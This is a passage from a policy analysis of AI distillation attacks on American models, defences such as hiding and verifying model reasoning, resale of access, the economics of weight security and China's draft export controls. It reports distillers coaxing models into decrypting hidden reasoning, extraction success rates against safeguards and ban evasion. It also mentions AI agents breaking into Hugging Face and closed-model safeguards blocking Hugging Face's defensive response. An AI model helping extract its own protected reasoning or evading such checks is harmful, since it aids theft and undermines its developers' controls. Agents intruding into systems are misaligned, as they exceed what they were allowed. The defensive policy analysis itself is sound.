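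The Chinese government has rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, instead defended distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. That defence makes sense only if Chinese companies distil models or may want to.

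Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with Chinese ones, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs. Fortune (2026) set the accusation beside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to whether the copying took place. Still, large-scale copying very probably did take place, because the company gave names, dates and methods that its rivals could contest, and OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

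Distillation's effect on Chinese models is far less certain. CNAS says a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that competent companies in a competitive market would not keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but it can't establish how much.

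### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies have concentrated on hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Customers see a summary, but their software also receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. In 2026, distillers found ways to make the models decrypt this material and write it out.

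Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two changes. For new accounts, and for all accounts on some of its latest models, Anthropic checks that nobody has altered the conversation that led to the hidden reasoning. Several of the newest models also ignore encrypted reasoning from an unrelated account, so distillers can't easily move it to a new account after a ban. Honest developers whose programs edit earlier messages have to rewrite those programs or accept that the model loses its earlier reasoning.

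Anthropic also runs a two-stage filter for extraction attempts, bans accounts, caps their use and bills for the requests it blocks. If 99 in 100 requests fail and each costs the same, a usable answer costs a hundred times as much. But billing deters only distillers who pay their own bills, and Anthropic says that many of the fraudulent accounts run on stolen credit cards and login details.

On 12 October, Anthropic said these measures had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent, while wrongly blocking fewer than one request in a thousand (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The company might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result, according to Hindustan Times. Its willingness to lose that much makes it more believable that the measures turn away real traffic.

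OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*).

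Anthropic's figure estimates how much reasoning real distillers take, but Anthropic can count only what it detects, so the figure would also fall if distillers disguised themselves better. OpenAI's figure measures how well its own test attacks perform, and real distillers may invent different ones. Even if Anthropic's reduction applied to all 190 million exchanges, between 1.9 and 19 million would remain, more than twice the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

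Hiding the reasoning may also matter less than the companies' emphasis suggests. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with only what customers see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student given the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only when the students could use the most computing power tested. With less, the other student did better. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills, but its experiment suggests that a distiller with enough chips for the further training can do well with only what customers see.

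Programming is especially hard to protect. A customer's own computer usually edits the files and runs the tests, so the customer has to see every action the model asks for. ChinaTalk points out that a distiller can train on these actions, check the code by running it, and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. It also cites research in which a model reconstructed plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions.

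### The trade in resold access

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they significantly raise the cost or reduce the quality of the resulting models. A Chinese developer will keep distilling as long as that costs less than developing the same capabilities on its own. RAND therefore thinks broader policy tools might be needed.

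The market for access supports RAND's view. American companies don't sell their best models in China, so resellers known as transfer stations buy access through foreign accounts and pass it on. CNAS found that the leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites had made over 50,000 sales, and that another lists the cost of bans as an ordinary operating expense. Most customers want help with everyday work such as translation or programming, and their requests make a distiller's requests harder to spot. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

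A developer can also buy existing conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' exchanges. The people who wrote those requests may have been ordinary users who didn't know anyone would sell their conversations, in which case a filter that looks for suspicious questions would find nothing. American cloud companies also make detection harder. CNAS notes that Amazon's privacy promises can prevent a model's developer from seeing the requests that customers send to the model through Amazon.

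Distillation has no obvious legal remedy. LawAI doubts that trade secret law covers ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can get. It thinks hidden reasoning would be different, and Anthropic now says distillers obtained that too. CNAS wants the government to put resellers on the Entity List, but BIS doesn't treat answering requests over a network as a controlled export, so a listing might not stop American companies from serving them. CNAS therefore also recommends an emergency order forbidding such services. Just Security proposes escalating from the Entity List to full financial sanctions against the Chinese developers, and warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

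### Whether a copier can overtake

Some Chinese executives think distillation holds a company back. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, barred the company's AI division from distilling any models except ByteDance's own. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. Another report said his reason was to avoid trouble with the White House. ByteDance had not allowed distillation of closed models since 2023, so the new order may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

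Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it went without distillation. This is useful evidence that distillation works, since he had no reason to exaggerate how much his own policy was hurting the company. ByteDance can accept falling behind because it earns money from other businesses, but companies that depend on income from their models may not be able to go without distillation.

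A model trained only to imitate its teacher can at best equal it, but a developer can distil first and then improve the model by reinforcement learning. In dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026), Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, at finding and exploiting security flaws. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one group's internal test and the distillation is unproven. But the result fits how reinforcement learning works, because a program can check whether an attack succeeded without comparing it with the teacher's answer.

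Timing is a bigger obstacle than the ceiling. A distiller has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train its student, while the teacher's owner is already training the next model. To get ahead, the distiller needs enough compute to go well beyond what it copied, and chip controls are meant to deny it that compute.

Some observers therefore worry about cutting Chinese developers off. The article in Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret this if their rivals learn to reach the frontier on their own. The argument resembles Huang's about chips and has a similar weakness. A developer that stops distilling has to replace copying with reinforcement learning, which takes more computing power, so a shortage of chips would hurt it more than before.

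### What open access does to the two restrictions

When a model is on public sale, a Chinese developer has less to gain from stealing its weights, because it can already copy part of the model's ability by distillation. Theft would still give it the rest at once, including skills that are blocked for customers. If the new defences against distillation work, theft becomes more attractive, so companies that hide their models' reasoning should expect more attempts to steal the weights.

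A rival can't distil a model without access to its answers, so it would have to steal the weights or develop the same abilities itself. Weight security therefore matters most for models that the public can't use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil two such models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Weight security offers less protection once the company sells a public version with similar abilities, because rivals can distil that version instead.

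Distillation removes some of the months of lead that chip controls provide, but a developer still needs chips to pretrain a model, improve it and serve it to millions of people. If the result of OpenAI's experiment with the two students holds more widely, hiding the reasoning makes a distiller depend more on its own reinforcement learning. Chip controls would then be more valuable with the defences in place.

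The November rule limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent abroad, but it doesn't cover the answers generated on American companies' chips. A Chinese developer barred from renting a large cluster in Malaysia can still buy the output of a much larger one in the United States while its accounts stay open. In practice, the American AI companies decide how much of this output Chinese developers get, and they may lose a paying customer each time they close an account.

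## What weight security is worth when rivals publish their own weights

Weight security and defences against distillation keep rivals from copying American models, but they can't stop a Chinese developer from training an equally good model and publishing it. According to the publication claim, guarding American models is therefore a waste of money unless chip controls keep Chinese developers from catching up.

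### Why guarding a model may buy only months

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one in August. From August on, anyone who might have stolen the American weights can download the Chinese ones instead. Guarding the weights has kept a model this capable out of their hands for seven months, and better security could not have extended that period, because the American company doesn't control what its rival publishes. If five Chinese developers reach the same level between August and December, the period ends when the first of them publishes, even if the other four keep their models closed.

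For criminals, a published model is at least as convenient as a stolen one. They can get it without breaking into an American AI company, and its developer can't see what they do with it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, calls its safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

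Just Security applies similar reasoning to export controls. It accepts that they may gain time but doubts they can succeed once open-weight releases, and the many developers who adapt them, have spread innovation around the world. Neither argument rules out a delay, so the dispute is about how valuable a delay is.

### The value of a delay

The harm that weight security prevents can be written as a simple product:

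value of security = reduction in the chance of theft × lag × harm per month

The lag here is the time until somebody publishes an equivalent model. The harm per month is the harm a thief would do with the weights each month until then.

In an invented example, a thief would do $100 million of harm a month. The table uses three lags from earlier sections. The average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was four months in early 2026, the average Chinese lag since 2023 is seven months, and the Institute for Progress estimates the lag without distillation at 13 months.

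| Lag | Harm from a theft on the first day | Value of cutting the chance of that theft from 40 to 10 per cent | Value of cutting the risk of theft from 3 to 1 per cent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $400 million | $120 million | $15 million |
| 7 months | $700 million | $210 million | $45 million |
| 13 months | $1,300 million | $390 million | $143 million |

If the only danger is a theft on the first day, each extra month of lag makes the same security measures worth $30 million more. A programme that cost $200 million per model would lose money at a lag of four months, roughly break even at seven months and clearly pay for itself at 13 months.

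In the last column, the thief can steal the weights at any time before the rival publishes. The value then rises much faster than the lag. It is more than nine times as high with a 13-month lag as with a four-month one, because the thief has more time both to steal the model and to use it afterwards. The company also has to guard the weights for longer, which offsets part of the gain.

Chip controls make weight security more valuable by lengthening the lag. In the simple model, doubling the compute ratio adds 3.25 months if distillation recovers a fixed number of months. In the example with a theft on the first day, that makes the same security measures worth almost $100 million more. Without chip controls, the measures would still have some value unless Chinese developers could publish an equal model almost at once.

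The calculation covers a single model, but American companies keep making new ones. If a company makes a new model every four months and the lag is also four months, it always has one model that nobody else has matched in public, and if the lag is 13 months, it has three or four. Even a short lag therefore leaves the company with a model to guard, though the shorter the lag, the less a thief would gain over what anyone can download.

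### Why some months are worth more than others

Harm per month is unlikely to stay constant, especially for hacking. Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

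If these organisations fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, then of every 100 flaws, 41 are left after four months, 21 after seven and between five and six after 13. Delay then reduces the harm even after a rival publishes, an effect the simple product leaves out. But the organisations fix 59 flaws in the first four months and only about 15 in the six months after the seventh, so the extra months that chip controls add would be worth less for patching than the first few.

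Defenders outside the selected group benefit much less from the delay, and some of them need open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's response to the attack, so it used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. If they are right, early publication does some good, which should be weighed against the benefits of delay.

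Publication also gives defenders a warning. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills and published what they found. When a government steals weights secretly, defenders get no such warning and may keep relying on defences that the stolen model can defeat. A secret user may therefore do more damage than a single user of a published model, although the published model has far more users.

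Whether a published model is as good as a stolen one depends on the skill in question. Kimi K3 topped a ranking for programming web pages but, unlike the best American models, failed every test of exploiting a browser flaw to take full control. A thief who wanted that skill could not have downloaded it from Moonshot. The calculation should therefore use the lag for the skill the thief wants, because an overall index can be badly wrong about it.

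Chinese developers may be widening this difference on purpose. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers leaving offensive material out of training a good but imperfect balance of cost and effect. How long such reductions delay attackers depends on how much hacking skill a good programming model can relearn with little training, which the public tests do not measure.

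Weight security gains the most valuable months when it protects models that companies keep to themselves. If scaling01's trend holds, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's score more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had a version of it, close to the longest lag in the table. If the first Chinese developer to match such a model keeps its own weights closed, the protected period lasts until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model.

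### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Chinese companies have had good reasons to publish their weights. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that openness cost them revenue but won them trust, brand recognition and users around the world. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

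The Chinese government has also had reasons to support open-source AI. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also warned in the speech about the pace of AI.

The Ministry of Commerce was reportedly already discussing controls on models and chips with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that month, and might restrict the transfer of weights abroad (*Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, a podcast by the Chinese-policy consultancy Trivium China). By November Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. It had also withheld the weights of the earlier Qwen3-Max, so this was not a complete change of policy.

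### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&amp;N, the draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

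The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for faster training and inference.

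ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations in training. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵. Only four models had passed two trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 would also pass that mark, with about three trillion, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

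The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use. It mentions overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, so a small model might qualify by placing in the top ten on one narrow test.

Reports differ on how these conditions relate to training data. The Straits Times says they apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The law firm JT&N treats important data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, which would mean a model could need one for its size alone. It describes exceptions for important data, for instance if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets certain safety conditions.

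For open releases, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. A ministry spokesperson explained them in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says it would basically grant as soon as the exporter files. Selling access over a network would need no licence. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

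If the fast track works as the ministry describes, it would delay publication by days. But Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what the process would mean in practice. In the earlier example, a two-month review would lengthen the lag from seven months to nine and make American weight security worth $60 million more. Chinese export controls would then partly serve the purpose of American chip controls.

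The draft would probably affect hacking abilities most. It would prohibit the export of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code, if it passes certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't cover a prohibited export, so developers have a reason to remove these abilities before they publish a model. Tencent and Moonshot cut back their models' hacking abilities within weeks of the proposal, though it may not have been their only reason. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

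Comments closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue in the following weeks. Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft in mid-November. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), posted on 20 November, called the scope of the controls unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated them as a proposal on 3 December, but the firm appears to have written it before comments closed.

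One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad or licensing them to foreigners. JT&N says this covers licensing model weights. It is uncertain whether publishing weights for free counts, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

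The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the catalogue is final. A company with a large model nearly ready can publish it now and avoid any licence requirement, so the proposal may shorten the lag before lengthening it. Later, developers might keep their models just below two trillion weights, although the top-ten condition could still apply to them.

The columnist Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. According to Trivium China, only a major security incident could change the government's mind. If that happened, a registration and licensing system would let officials act quickly, because they would know about each large release beforehand and could end automatic licence approval.

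### Whether a shortage of chips leads to publication

Chip controls may encourage rivals to publish their weights. A developer that can't serve many users on its own chips can give away the weights and let other companies run the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights can therefore reach customers through chips it isn't allowed to buy.

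A developer that publishes its weights earns little when other companies host the model. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves little for the company that trained the model. A developer short of chips could instead keep its weights private and license them to a foreign cloud company for a share of the revenue. Developers can also have reasons to publish other than a shortage of chips. Meta, for example, released its Llama models while buying enormous numbers of chips.

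The behaviour of Chinese developers loosely fits the argument. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has kept several of its best models closed. Moonshot and Z.ai have less capacity of their own, and both have published their leading models. But Alibaba has published many Qwen models, and it may have withheld the latest one because of the draft catalogue. Three companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

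China's draft would strengthen the incentive to publish. A developer with enough chips could run its model itself and sell access without a licence. Installing the model on a foreign company's cloud would require an ordinary licence, while publishing it would require only an automatic one. Publishing would therefore be the easiest way for a developer short of chips to reach foreign users.

Tighter chip controls make weight security more valuable by lengthening a rival's lag, but they partly offset this gain if they also make the rival more likely to publish its weights. Suppose the lag is seven months, the rival has a 70 per cent chance of publishing when it catches up, and a model stays worth stealing for 24 months if the rival doesn't publish. Weight security is then useful for 12.1 months on average. If tighter controls lengthen the lag to 10.25 months but raise the chance of publication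 to 90 per cent, the average falls to 11.6 months. That 20-point rise is probably too large an assumption, because Chinese companies have many other reasons to publish. With a ten-point rise, the average would be 13 months, so the controls would still make security slightly more valuable.

### Where export law can still act

Developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing and proposed rules suggest where those chokepoints might be.

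A government has the most control over a model's weights before publication, while one company still holds the only copies, but it needs authority over that company. Washington can't require Moonshot to get a licence, though Beijing can. Washington has also given up the power it briefly claimed over American developers. The November rule on remote access formally rescinded the January 2025 framework, WilmerHale reports, and that framework had exempted published weights anyway. A new licence requirement for publication would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

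Developers can also take precautions before release without a licensing requirement. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Z.ai voluntarily did something similar before it published GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

Governments can still control chips after a model's weights are published. The November rule limits the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad, which also limits how widely they can run a published model, whoever made it. The rule does not restrict a criminal group in a country without chip controls.

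Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was also weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a place on the Entity List for Moonshot. Over 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American technology for its next model, but would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. Making hosts liable would probably drive the model off the main American clouds and make it less useful to ordinary businesses. Moonshot would then have less reason to publish, but attackers could keep using the copies on their own machines.

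The Manhattan Institute instead proposes that American companies publish capable versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once these pass independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate against theft and distillation. If the published versions were as good as the originals and came out a year later, guarding a model's weights could protect its abilities for at most a year. Using chip controls to extend China's lag beyond a year would then not make weight security any more valuable.
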